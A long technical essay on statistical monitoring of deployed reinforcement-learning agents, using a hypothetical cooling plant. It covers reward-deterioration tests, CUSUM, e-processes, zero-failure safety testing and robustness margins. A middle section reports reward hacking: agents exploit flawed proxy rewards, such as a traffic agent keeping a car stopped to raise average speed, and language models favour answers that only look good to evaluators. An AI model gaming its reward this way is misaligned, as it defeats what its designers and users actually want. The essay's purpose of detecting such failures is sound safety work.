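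Rewards in reinforcement learning can be too irregular for such a model. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recorded a trained agent on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Its rewards were correlated across hundreds of steps, and the correlation between two steps depended on their positions in the episode as well as the gap between them. The variance of the rewards also changed during the episode.

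### Treating each episode as a single observation

Greenberg and Mannor treat an episode of T steps as a single vector of T rewards instead of modelling each step separately. From reference data, they estimate the vector's mean, μ₀, which holds the average reward at each step. They also estimate its T-by-T covariance matrix, Σ₀, which describes how much the reward varies at each step and how strongly the rewards at each pair of steps vary together. Rewards within an episode can depend on each other in any way, but episodes must be independent of each other and follow the same distribution, and the policy must stay fixed.

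Their main test looks for a *uniform degradation*, in which the average reward falls by the same amount at every step. The statistic is

s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

where X is the vector of recent rewards, Σ is the covariance matrix for that stretch of time and 1 is a vector of ones. The monitor raises an alarm if s is too low. In words, s is a weighted sum of the rewards, and the weight of each step is the sum of its row in the inverse covariance matrix. When the steps are uncorrelated, each weight is simply 1 divided by the variance at that step, so noisy steps count for little. The stretch can end partway through an episode, so the monitor doesn't have to wait for the episode to finish.

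If the rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution and the degradation is uniform, no test with the same chance of a false alarm is more likely to detect it. Without normality, Greenberg and Mannor still prove that over many episodes the weighted sum is at least as powerful as the plain average. The gain depends on

G² = (1ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ 1)(1ᵀ Σ₀ 1) / T²

which equals 1 when all steps are independent and equally noisy, and grows as they become more unequal.

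The gain can be large in a building. Suppose each day at the plant is an episode, the reward has a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt-hour in the quiet half of the day and 10 in the busy half, and the steps are uncorrelated. G² is then about 25, so an operator watching the plain daily average would need about 25 days of data to match one day of the weighted sum, because noise in the busy hours hides changes in the quiet ones.

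Greenberg and Mannor propose a *partial-degradation* test for faults that affect only part of an episode. It subtracts the normal mean from the rewards, multiplies the result by Σ⁻¹ and adds up the values for each position in the episode. It then sums only the lowest fraction p of those totals. In the experiments p was 0.9, so the test ignored the tenth of positions with the highest totals. This avoids searching every possible subset of steps, and the test's power is close to optimal when the degradation is small.

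### Setting the threshold by resampling whole episodes

A monitor that repeats its test many times a day has many chances to raise a false alarm, and successive tests share most of their data. Standard corrections for repeated testing usually assume independent observations. Greenberg and Mannor instead use a *bootstrap*, which creates artificial data sets by drawing at random from real ones. They draw complete episodes, which preserves the correlations within each episode.

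The procedure runs before deployment:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the reference data, with repeats allowed, and join them into an artificial run of healthy operation.
2. Apply every planned test at every planned time in that run, and convert each result into a p-value, the probability of a result at least that low on a healthy system.
3. Record the smallest p-value in the run.
4. Repeat this many times, and set the threshold so that a chosen share of the artificial runs, such as 5%, would have raised an alarm.

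The same threshold can cover several tests at once, including tests with different lookback periods. A short period is enough to detect large faults quickly, but detecting small faults takes more data and so requires a longer one.

With B artificial samples, the method's smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). If more than the chosen share of healthy runs reach that minimum, no result can fall below the threshold, so the alarm can never sound. Greenberg and Mannor's code checks for this and warns the user to increase B or accept more false alarms.

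### Results on three simulated tasks

Greenberg and Mannor tested the method on agents that they had trained and then frozen.

| Task | Aim | Steps per episode | Reference episodes | Episodes per monitored run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Keep a pole upright | 200 | 3,000 | 30 |
| HalfCheetah | Run as fast as possible | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Humanoid | Walk without falling | 200 | 5,000 | 30 |

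They then changed the simulations in ways likely to harm the agent, such as heavier bodies, stronger gravity, random noise in the actions, or a higher control cost (the penalty for using force). They monitored 100 runs for each change. For comparison, they ran CUSUM, a test on the plain mean, and Hotelling's test, which looks for any change in the mean of a vector.

The bootstrap kept false alarms close to the intended 5% of runs on unchanged simulations, even though the rewards were neither independent nor normal. In the runs shown for all three tasks, the new tests detected every increase in control cost, usually within a few episodes, while the three standard tests mostly missed them. On Pendulum, the plain-mean test detected no change even when the control cost rose to 300% of its original value.

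The likely reason is noise. On Pendulum, the reward's variance is up to 100,000 times higher at some steps than at others, so the noisiest steps hide a small but consistent fall in reward at other steps. On HalfCheetah, the standard tests sometimes did better with the first 100 steps of an episode than with one or even ten full episodes, because the later steps added more noise than information.

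CUSUM's poor results may be partly due to its tuning. Greenberg and Mannor used a setting suited to a reward drop of one standard deviation at each step. CUSUM might have done better if tuned for smaller drops, though it would still have treated correlated rewards as independent.

The weighted test missed the degradation when the pendulum's pole became longer, because some rewards fell but those at the most heavily weighted steps rose slightly. The partial-degradation test also failed because the weights differed so extremely, although it had performed better with stronger gravity on HalfCheetah.

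A *mixed* test handled all of these cases reasonably well. It runs the partial-degradation test alongside standard ones and raises an alarm if any of them gives an extreme result, with the bootstrap adjusting the threshold for the extra chances of a false alarm. (The paper's main text lists the plain mean and Hotelling's test as the standard tests, but its appendix lists only the plain mean.) The mixed test never did much worse than the best of its components, so it is the safer choice for operators who don't know what kind of fault to expect.

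### Applying the method to a plant that never stops

In his summary of the work, Greenberg gives two main assumptions: the episodes are independent and identically distributed, and a record of valid episodes exists. A simulated pendulum restarts from scratch every 200 steps, but a cooling plant doesn't reset each day. Its days aren't independent, because a heatwave can last several days, and they aren't identically distributed, because July differs from January.

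The method needs a manageable amount of data. Greenberg and Mannor averaged the 1,000 steps of HalfCheetah into 40 blocks to keep the covariance matrix small, and found that 300 reference episodes were enough for reasonable results. The plant's owner could average each day into 24 hourly values. But 300 days is most of a year, so the reference data would mix several seasons. If the bootstrap drew single days at random, it would break up the heatwaves, underestimate how often low rewards persist for a week, and set a threshold that caused too many false alarms.

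Mathieu, Lefèvre and colleagues (2021), in *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations*, dealt with a similar problem in astronomy. Their data, daily sunspot counts from 278 observatories, were noisy, correlated and full of gaps. To remove the real changes in the Sun, they divided each observatory's count by the median across the network. They then ran CUSUM with thresholds from a *block bootstrap*, which draws stretches of consecutive observations to preserve the correlations within them. The monitor found small, lasting shifts that earlier analyses had missed.

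The plant's owner could do the same with blocks of about two weeks, drawn from the same season. First subtracting the reward expected for the outdoor temperature and cooling load would remove much of the harmless variation. A company with many plants could compare each one with the median of the rest, but this would hide any fault that affected them all at once, such as a bad software update.

The reference data also become less reliable when the policy changes. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed agents should keep learning. If they do, a shift in reward may come from a change in the agent rather than in the plant.

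### More recent methods

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) monitors the rewards of cooperating agents, where a change in one agent's policy can alter the rewards of the others. An alarm in this setting indicates that past experience may be out of date, but not necessarily that anything has broken.

Sequential tests can also help operators decide whether to accept a new policy. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) tried one on 76 pairs of driving policies, of which 12 were real improvements, 59 were losses and 5 were close to zero. The test accepted 11 of the 12 improvements and none of the other pairs. In the paper's main runs, it used less than half the data of a full evaluation.

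Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), of the company Semarx Research, challenge reward monitoring more directly in *The Informational Cost of Agency*. They measured how well an agent's observations and actions predict what it observes next. They applied eight kinds of disturbance to 21 HalfCheetah agents, for 168 trials in all. Their monitor detected 89.3% of the disturbances with a median delay of 42 measurement windows, while a monitor on the reward detected 44.0% with a median delay of 184.

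The comparison provides little evidence about Greenberg and Mannor's tests, because its reward monitor was a simple rule that raised an alarm when the average reward moved more than three standard deviations from normal. The rival monitor applied the same rule to four measures and raised an alarm if any of them crossed its limit. With normally distributed data, one measure crosses its limit by chance in about 1 window in 370, and at least one of four could do so in as many as 1 in 93. Some of the rival's additional detections may therefore have been false alarms. Even so, moderate sensor noise is a plausible example of a fault that would barely change the reward, because a policy can partly compensate for it.

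### Faults that leave the reward unchanged or raise it

If a fault doesn't change the distribution of the reward, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero and the delay formula gives an infinite delay. A better test or a longer record cannot help, because the rewards contain no information about the fault. For example, a monitor on the plant's energy savings cannot detect bacteria in an idle cooling tower.

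A fault that raises the reward is even less likely to trigger an alarm designed to detect falls. Suppose a fault lets the water run warmer, and the energy saved rises by half a standard deviation. The average CUSUM score then drops from −0.125 to −0.375 per step, so the total stays even closer to zero than on a healthy plant.

A second CUSUM for rises would catch this. To keep the total at one false alarm a year, each test could be allowed one every two years, which raises the threshold by log 2 and the delay by only about 6 steps, or half an hour. Persuading someone to investigate is harder, because the alarm means the plant is saving more money than usual.

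Monitoring each component of the reward separately also helps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a network controller that is rewarded for the amount of data it carries and penalized for delay and energy use. If the weight on data is too high, the slowest messages can exceed their permitted delay while the total reward looks good. The textbook recommends plotting each component, along with measures of real performance that are not in the reward.

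### When reward rises and true performance falls

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) reported the most thorough early experiments on this problem in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents with nine deliberately flawed rewards in an Atari game and in simulations of road traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment. They call the flawed reward the *proxy* and compare it with a *true reward* that represents what the designers wanted.

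As the agents' neural networks got larger, the proxy reward tended to rise. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell abruptly at a certain network size. In one traffic simulation, the aim was to shorten journeys where cars join a motorway, but the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to keep the car stopped on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also increased the average journey time.

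These falls appeared between agents of different sizes, not over time in one deployed agent. A frozen policy will not learn such a trick, but its replacement might. In the Atari game, the true reward also declined with longer training, after first improving with the proxy. An unexpected jump in reward after an update is therefore a good reason to check the plant's actual performance.

Some of the cases are also debatable. The insulin agent counted as misaligned because its treatment cost more, even though it reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, as its proxy required. Many patients would not call that a failure. All but one of the abrupt falls came from the traffic simulations.

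Checking for a weak correlation between the proxy and the true reward does not reliably give advance warning that the true reward will fall. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 episodes for each agent and found it positive in most cases, even where the true reward later fell. A proxy that tracks real performance well in the reference data may stop doing so once an agent has learned to exploit the difference between the two.

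They also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted one. One detector ranked a bad policy above an acceptable one 88.9% of the time on one traffic task, but only 45.2% of the time on the pandemic task, where guessing would score 50%. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task. Each test set had only 10 to 23 policies.

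Later work found the same pattern in large language models. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy reward correlates with quality early in training, but further optimisation can favour answers that only look good to the evaluator.

An agent's behaviour may change before its reward does. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an agent being trained to search for information showed a spike in searching and reading steps per episode about fifteen training steps before its reward fell. The proposed alarm triggers when this count exceeds 1.5 times normal, a rule of thumb from those runs. At the cooling plant, a comparable measure would be how often the agent changes the pump settings, although the normal range would have to come from the plant's own records.

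## Setting an alarm on the number of violations

When a fault leaves the reward unchanged, operators have to find it in the violation log. The hypothetical plant has only about ten violations a year when healthy, so any alarm on that log must rely on very few events. Having so few events also makes it hard for the owner to show that a plant is safe, because a few months without a violation is weaker evidence than most people would guess.

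### What a run without violations proves

Suppose the plant exceeds its temperature limit with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of n steps without a violation is then (1 − p)^n. If a given p would make such a run less than 5% likely, the owner can rule out that p with 95% confidence. The highest rate the owner cannot rule out is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p ≈ 3/n

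since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the plant needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0001) = 29,956 steps without a violation, or 104 days. The same formula appears in Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, where it gives about 600 test photographs to show that age-checking software misses fewer than 0.5% of under-age customers.

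The healthy plant would almost certainly fail this test. Its true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, so it averages three violations in 104 days and has a 5% chance of having none. Even a plant ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time.

The owner has to choose a test in advance and can't extend it because the plant has a violation on, say, day 90. The 104-day test allows no violations, a test that allows one takes about 165 days, and one that allows two takes about 219. If the owner starts with the shortest test and moves on to the next one after each failure, a plant at the limit has a 9.4% chance of passing one of them, not 5%. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) make the same point about road tests of driver-assistance systems in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. They say that a hazardous event before the end of an ordinary fixed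 test means failure, and the tester must start a new test.

The formula also assumes that every step is equally risky. If all the plant's violations happen on hot afternoons, 104 winter days without a violation are no evidence about the risk on those afternoons. Running 100 identical plants for one day would supply nearly enough steps, but all in the same day's weather. To support a rate of 1 in 10,000 for hot afternoons alone, a plant with fifteen such afternoons a year would need 416 of them without a violation, which would take 28 years.

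Betschinske and colleagues describe a shortcut that splits the violation rate into how often a dangerous condition occurs and how often the system fails under that condition. According to weather records, hot afternoons make up 1% of the plant's steps. If violations never happen at other times, the owner can support an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 by showing that fewer than 1 in 100 hot steps has a violation. If the steps were independent, that would take 299 hot steps without a violation, or just over four afternoons. The real figure would be higher, because the 72 steps of one afternoon share the same weather and are far from independent.

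### How many miles a driverless car must cover

The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report on driverless cars. It starts from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

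That distance is only enough to put an upper bound on the death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, since the relative error after x deaths is 1.96/√x. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number.

The first of these distances no longer looks impossible. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles without a human driver. At the four million miles a week they had reached by June 2026, they would cover another 275 million in about 16 months. Passing the test also requires that nobody died and that the cars and their surroundings stayed the same throughout, but Waymo keeps updating its software and entering new cities.

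The rates of more frequent events can be estimated much sooner. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over that distance, these rates amount to about 64 crashes for Waymo and 203 for human drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 64 crashes are enough to estimate Waymo's rate to within about 25%, which easily distinguishes it from the human rate. We can infer little about deaths from this, though, unless deaths fall in proportion to crashes.

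Later calculations keep the formula but differ in their inputs. ISO 21448, a car-industry standard for hazards that arise without any part breaking, sets the test distance at −ln(α) divided by the acceptable rate, where α is the chance of passing a system that is only just too dangerous. Betschinske and colleagues report that the standard's example uses 67% confidence and that the standard does not prescribe a level. Under the formula, 99% confidence would take about four times as much driving.

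Another approach allows for cars that improve as they drive. Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, assumes that the failure rate falls as a power of the distance covered. In his example, the cars reach the target after four trillion miles if the exponent is 0.5, and after about 10²¹ miles if it is 0.3. Perrone, who runs a self-driving company, takes this difference as a sign of how much the speed of learning matters. The difference is also a reason not to rely on the model, because nobody knows the exponent that accurately.

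### Adding evidence from before the test

Kalra and Paddock count only the miles driven. Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, thinks their conclusion is right under that restriction. In a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), he says that anyone whose only evidence is driving without accidents has to wait a long time. He and his colleagues have developed a method for including other evidence, such as the results of design checks.

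Bayesian statistics does this with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believes about the failure rate before the test. The test results then update it. With few or no failures in the data, the answer depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, which the assessor may have chosen for mathematical convenience. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, therefore ask the assessor to state only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. Their method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, uses the prior least favourable to the system among all those that fit this statement.

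If the test has no failures, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. Reaching 95% confidence then takes about

n = ln( 19(1 − θ)/θ ) / (p − ε)

steps or miles, where 19 is the odds corresponding to 95%. Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the human death rate, with a goal of cars 100 times safer. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars meet the goal needs 69 million miles without a death. One who is only 10% confident needs 476 million, well above Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

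For the cooling plant, with a goal of 1 violation in a million steps, the same two assessors would need 26 days and 180 days. An assessor who starts out 50% confident would need 103 days, almost the same as with no prior at all. For one who starts out 95% confident, the formula gives zero days, because the prior alone is enough to support the claim.

The question is then how to choose θ. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest basing it on what proportion of the similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of dangerous faults. They have in mind simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops a car. This is reasonable for a thermostat that cuts in when the water gets too warm, since thousands of plants have one, but a newly trained policy has no such record.

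Betschinske and colleagues are more sceptical, because no standard method exists for turning earlier evidence into a prior, and a small software change can make experience with the previous version irrelevant. Until such a method exists, they recommend a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible and again requires 275 million miles. Even the choice of a prior meant to be neutral can change the result. The widely used Jeffreys prior puts more weight on rates near zero and would cut the plant's test from 104 days to 67. For an owner who wants to use prior evidence, the most honest course is probably to publish the required number of days for several values of θ.

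### Applying CUSUM to violations

A monitor in service has a different task, which is to notice when the rate goes up. The cumulative-sum test works on a log of zeros and ones just as it does on rewards, and hospitals have long used it to watch for rising death rates after surgery. Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues (2023), in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R*, give the score for each result. With a healthy rate p₀ and a faulty rate p₁, it is

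violation: ln(p₁/p₀)  safe step: ln( (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) )

To detect a rise in the violation rate from 1 in 10,000 steps to 1 in 1,000, the alarm adds 2.303 to the total for each violation and subtracts 0.0009 for each safe step. About nine days of safe steps cancel one violation.

After the fault, the total climbs by an average of 0.0014 per step. With the threshold of 11.56 used for the rewards, the first-order formula gives a delay of 11.56/0.0014, or about 8,240 steps. That is 29 days, during which the water would exceed its limit about eight times.

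This threshold of 11.56 is far too high for such sparse data and would put false alarms roughly 3,000 years apart. The formula behind it treats every step as a chance for a false alarm, but the total can cross the threshold only at a violation, and a healthy plant has about ten of those a year. An exact calculation, which assumes independent steps and a total that starts at zero, gives a threshold of about 3.7 for one false alarm a year. The average delay is then about 2,450 steps, or 8.5 days, during which two or three violations occur. Gomon and colleagues describe two common ways to set the threshold. One uses the average time between false alarms on a healthy system, as here, and the other uses the chance of a false alarm within a fixed period. Their software uses the second, but other packages can compute the first for logs of zeros and ones.

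At that threshold, an operator could apply the test with a calendar. The alarm goes off if two violations occur within 3.5 days or three occur within 12 days.

Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the violation rate only doubled, the same test would take about 101 days on average to raise an alarm.

### Comparing the two alarms

The 0.0014 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the violation log, in *nats*, the unit of information for natural logarithms. A fall in reward of 0.053 standard deviations gives the same divergence. At the plant, that fall is about 0.2 kilowatt-hours out of the usual 20, so a 1% dip in savings is about as easy to detect as a tenfold rise in violations.

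| Change | Nats per step | First-order delay | Delay with one false alarm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward falls by 0.5 standard deviations | 0.125 | 8 hours | 6 hours |
| Reward falls by 0.1 | 0.005 | 8 days | 4 days |
| Reward falls by 0.053 | 0.0014 | 29 days | 10 days |
| Violations rise tenfold | 0.0014 | 29 days | 8.5 days |

The last column uses Siegmund's approximation for the rewards and the exact calculation for the violations. Each reward test is tuned to the drop in reward shown in its row. All four rows assume independent steps, which makes monitoring the reward look better than it is, more so than monitoring violations, because real rewards are strongly correlated.

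The table shows that the reward is the better signal for any fault that noticeably lowers it. If a fault leaves the reward unchanged, only the violation test can detect it, with a delay of 8.5 days at best. Operators should therefore run both tests. If each test is allowed one false alarm every two years, the violation test's delay rises from 8.5 days to about 10, and the reward test's delay for the largest fall in reward rises by about half an hour.

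### Gaps between violations

Operators who count violations by the month may not notice a fault that begins on the 2nd until the 31st. A chart of the time between violations updates as soon as a new violation happens. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) describes an earlier method of this kind, which transforms these times so that they roughly follow a normal distribution and then applies standard charts to them.

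An even simpler version, which raises an alarm whenever two violations are less than 3.5 days apart, does nearly as well at the plant. Before the tenfold rise, gaps between violations average 35 days, and about 9.5% are shorter than 3.5 days. With ten violations a year, that means about one false alarm a year. After the rise, 63% of gaps are that short, and the average delay is about 9 days, half a day longer than with CUSUM.

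A healthy plant's violation rate also varies with the weather. Gomon and colleagues describe a continuous-time chart, designed for patients who differ in their risk of dying, that compares the number of events with the number expected. Adapted to the plant, the chart would add 2.303 to a running total for each violation and subtract nine times the number expected from a healthy plant in the same conditions. A healthy plant averages 0.72 violations on a hot afternoon, so a hot afternoon without violations lowers the total by 6.5, enough to cancel two earlier violations. In cool weather, the chart subtracts almost nothing because a healthy plant has almost no violations. A violation on a cool day therefore rightly stays in the total until the next hot spell.

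### Clustered violations

All these methods treat violations as independent, but water that is too warm now will probably still be too warm in five minutes. Suppose every violation at the healthy plant lasts two steps instead of one. The second step raises the CUSUM total to 4.6, above the threshold, so a chart that counts steps would give a false alarm every 35 days instead of once a year.

The remedy is for the operators to count onsets, recording one event when the water first exceeds the limit and no new event until it has stayed below the limit for some period, such as six hours. Without that period, water hovering around the limit would produce many separate onsets. The healthy rate must also be calculated from onsets.

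The number of onsets doesn't reflect how long each violation lasts. If a fault lengthened violations from five minutes to three hours without making them more frequent, the count would stay the same, so duration needs its own alarm. Events separated by a six-hour quiet period can also still be related. In a heatwave, the plant may overheat on three afternoons in a row, and these will count as three independent pieces of evidence on a chart that doesn't adjust for the weather.

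### When nobody knows the healthy rate

CUSUM requires the violation rate of a healthy agent, which is hard to measure when violations are rare. Ten violations in a year of reference data are compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 5 to 18 a year. If the operators believe the rate is 1 in 10,000 and it is really 1 in 5,000, false alarms will come every 101 days on average instead of once a year.

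A record with no violations is worse still, because the obvious estimate of the violation rate is zero. The score for a violation is then log(p₁/0), which is infinite, so the first violation will always trigger the alarm. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) discusses the same flaw in forecasting, where assigning zero probability to an event brings an unlimited penalty if it happens. Adding half an event to the count and one to the number of trials gives an estimate that always does better than the obvious one under that scoring rule. After 104 days without a violation, the plant's estimated rate is about 1 in 60,000.

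Ross and colleagues' method doesn't require an estimate of the healthy rate. At each step, it splits the log in two at every possible point and tests whether the later part has too large a share of the violations for its length. Suppose the plant has had five violations in 400 days, three of them in the last 20. If the rate had never changed, the chance of at least three of the five falling in those 20 days would be about 0.1%, whatever the rate was. Because the method picks the most extreme of many splits, it needs a stricter threshold than a single comparison would.

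In simulations, this method performed about as well as a CUSUM that was given both rates. It suits the plant less well, because Ross and colleagues computed their thresholds for events that happen half the time. When the healthy rate was 1 in 100, false alarms were about twice as far apart as intended. They warn that the effect grows at lower rates, so the alarm would be slow at 1 in 10,000.

### Betting that the rate is too high

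The owner can also choose an acceptable rate and test whether the plant exceeds it, which requires no estimate of what is normal. However, repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a 30-day month has a 5.7% chance of three or more violations, so an operator who uses that threshold every month has about an even chance of at least one false alarm within a year. For the same reason, Gomon and colleagues advise against running a new comparison of hospitals' death rates each period. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who continuously checks an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

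An *e-process* allows any number of looks. It works like the balance of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the hypothesis that the chance of a violation is at most 1 in 10,000 at every step, whatever happened before. In the simplest version, a violation multiplies the balance by 10 and a safe step multiplies it by 0.9991. If the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the average multiplier is

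0.0001 × 10 + 0.9999 × 0.9991 ≈ 1

so the bets are fair, and at any lower rate they lose money on average. Whenever the gambler decides to stop, the expected balance is therefore at most 1. *Ville's inequality* follows:

P( the balance ever reaches 1/α ) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the balance reaches 20. If the chance of this were more than 5%, the expected balance on stopping would be more than 1, which is impossible. An operator who raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even after checking every five minutes for decades. At the plant, two violations in the first 6 days or three in the first 15 are enough to raise the alarm.

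The CUSUM scores are the natural logarithms of these multipliers; for example, ln 10 is 2.303. Unlike CUSUM, the e-process has no reset, so it is slow to detect a fault that begins late. After 100 healthy days, the balance has typically shrunk to a few billionths of a unit, and it would need about 55 days after the fault begins to reach 20. The gambler can solve this by opening a new account with 1 unit every day. Each account has an expected balance of at most 1, so the expected total can't exceed the expected number of days. If the alarm sounds when the accounts total 365, false alarms are on average at least a year apart.

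The size of the bets also affects which increases the alarm detects. With the multipliers above, the balance tends to shrink unless the violation rate is at least about 4 in 10,000, so the alarm would usually miss a mere doubling. Dividing the initial unit among bets of several sizes helps catch both small and large increases, though each then takes somewhat longer to detect. Operators can make similar bets on how close the water comes to its limit.

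To show that a plant is safe, the gambler can bet in the opposite direction, against the hypothesis that the rate is 1 in 10,000 or more, using multipliers suited to a rate of 1 in 100,000. With no violations, the balance reaches 20 after 116 days, slightly longer than the fixed 104-day test. But each violation adds only about 89 days, whereas in the fixed test it sends the owner back to the start. Betschinske and colleagues similarly conclude that the main advantage of an older sequential test is the freedom to stop or continue as results come in, rather than a shorter minimum test.

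Zhou and colleagues use pairs of e-processes to audit AI systems, one to show that a system has a serious weakness and the other to show that the auditor's search has failed to find one. In some audits they reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations, which is possible when failures are common within the weak spot. At the plant, 20 steps take 100 minutes, and going that long without a violation would prove nothing.

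### When one violation is enough

The fastest of these tests that keeps false alarms to one a year needs two or three violations after a fault to raise an alarm, so it suits only limits where that many violations would be acceptable. They probably would be if the water were slightly too warm for five minutes. But if the water flowed so slowly that it could freeze and burst the chiller's tubes, the plant should shut down at the first violation, or preferably before it.

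The same applies to a violation that a working safeguard should have made impossible. If an independent cut-off is supposed to stop the chiller before the flow falls below its limit, a single reading below that limit means the cut-off or the flow meter has failed. Whichever failed needs repair, however good the plant's record.

An ongoing violation also calls for immediate action, because the operators can see that the operating theatres are overheating without knowing whether the long-run violation rate has risen. They can hand the plant to a simpler, trusted controller first and look for the cause afterwards.

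Stopping after one event can also invalidate the earlier evidence. Zhao and colleagues point out that a fatal crash might force a company to redesign its cars, and the miles driven before the redesign might then no longer count. Similarly, if the plant's owner retrained the policy, the 104 days would start again.

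## Measuring how close the system is to a violation

The thermometer reading shows how close the water came to its limit, which a zero in the violation log doesn't. If the operators keep that reading instead of reducing it to a yes or no, every step provides some evidence about safety, and an alarm can go off before the first violation.

### The margin

The *margin* is the signed distance between a measured quantity and its limit. If the water must stay below 8 degrees Celsius, the margin is 8 minus the temperature. It is 0.6 degrees when the water is at 7.4, and −0.3 when the water is at 8.3.

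A rough calculation shows how much sooner a fault can be detected from the margin than from the violation log. Suppose the hypothetical plant's margin follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The plant violates its limit once in 10,000 steps if the average margin is 3.72 degrees, and once in 1,000 steps if a fault reduces the average to 3.09 degrees. That fall of 0.63 standard deviations provides 0.198 nats of information per step, about 140 times as much as the violation log. By the first-order formula, a cumulative-sum test on the margin would detect the fault in about 58 steps, or 5 hours, compared with 29 days for the log.

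The 5 hours would be longer if the readings were correlated, as it is for rewards. The gain also depends on the fault shifting ordinary readings. A fault that only causes occasional temperature rises of several degrees would barely change the average margin, so the operators still need to count violations.

They also have to choose which quantity to measure. With the dirty heat exchanger, for example, the temperature margin stays the same for months while the pump's margin to full speed shrinks from week to week.

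### Rules that involve time

Many limits are more complicated than "stay below 8 degrees". A hospital might accept slightly warm water as long as it cools again soon. *Signal temporal logic*, or STL, is a formal language for such rules. It combines simple comparisons, such as "the temperature is below 8", using "and", "or" and "not", along with time operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

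Each STL rule has a *robustness value*, which extends the margin to the whole rule. It is positive if the system keeps the rule and negative if the system breaks it. For "always", it is the smallest margin in the period, because a single bad reading breaks the rule. For "eventually", it is the largest margin, because a single good reading is enough to satisfy the rule. When "and" joins two conditions, the robustness value is the smaller of their two values, and when "or" joins them, it is the larger.

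Suppose the plant has two rules. The water must always stay below 8 degrees, and in any three consecutive readings it must be below 7.5 at least once. Five readings give these margins:

| Reading | Temperature | Margin to 8 | Margin to 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The first rule has a robustness of 0.2, the smallest margin to 8. For the second rule, the largest margins to 7.5 in the three overlapping groups of three readings are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, so its robustness is 0.1, the smallest of these. The plant satisfied both rules but came closer to violating the second.

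Software can compute these values as the readings arrive. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a free tool that does this for robots and other machines. In its simplest example, a controlled signal must never exceed 1.1. One run narrowly kept the rule, with a robustness of +0.048, and another broke it by a wider margin, with a robustness of −0.198.

In live use, when a rule says the water must cool within the next ten minutes, the tool waits until the ten minutes are over and then evaluates the rule on past readings. Its result is therefore late by the length of the rule's time window. With regularly sampled data, the tool also checks the rule only at the times of the readings. If the plant's thermometer reports every five minutes, a two-minute spike can break the limit without affecting the robustness value.

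Taking the smallest of several margins can mislead when they have different units. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard example of a cart that balances a pole. The pole must stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre, and the robustness is the smaller of the two margins over 20 steps. The cart's margin never exceeds 2.4, so the pole can lean by up to 9.6 degrees before its angle affects the robustness. Dividing each margin by its normal size would fix this.

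Even so, the measure worked fairly well on that task. Lin and colleagues changed the gravity and the pole's length and weight, and found that robustness tracked the controller's success better than a measure of how unusual the motion was, because many unusual motions were safe.

### Estimating violation rates from near misses

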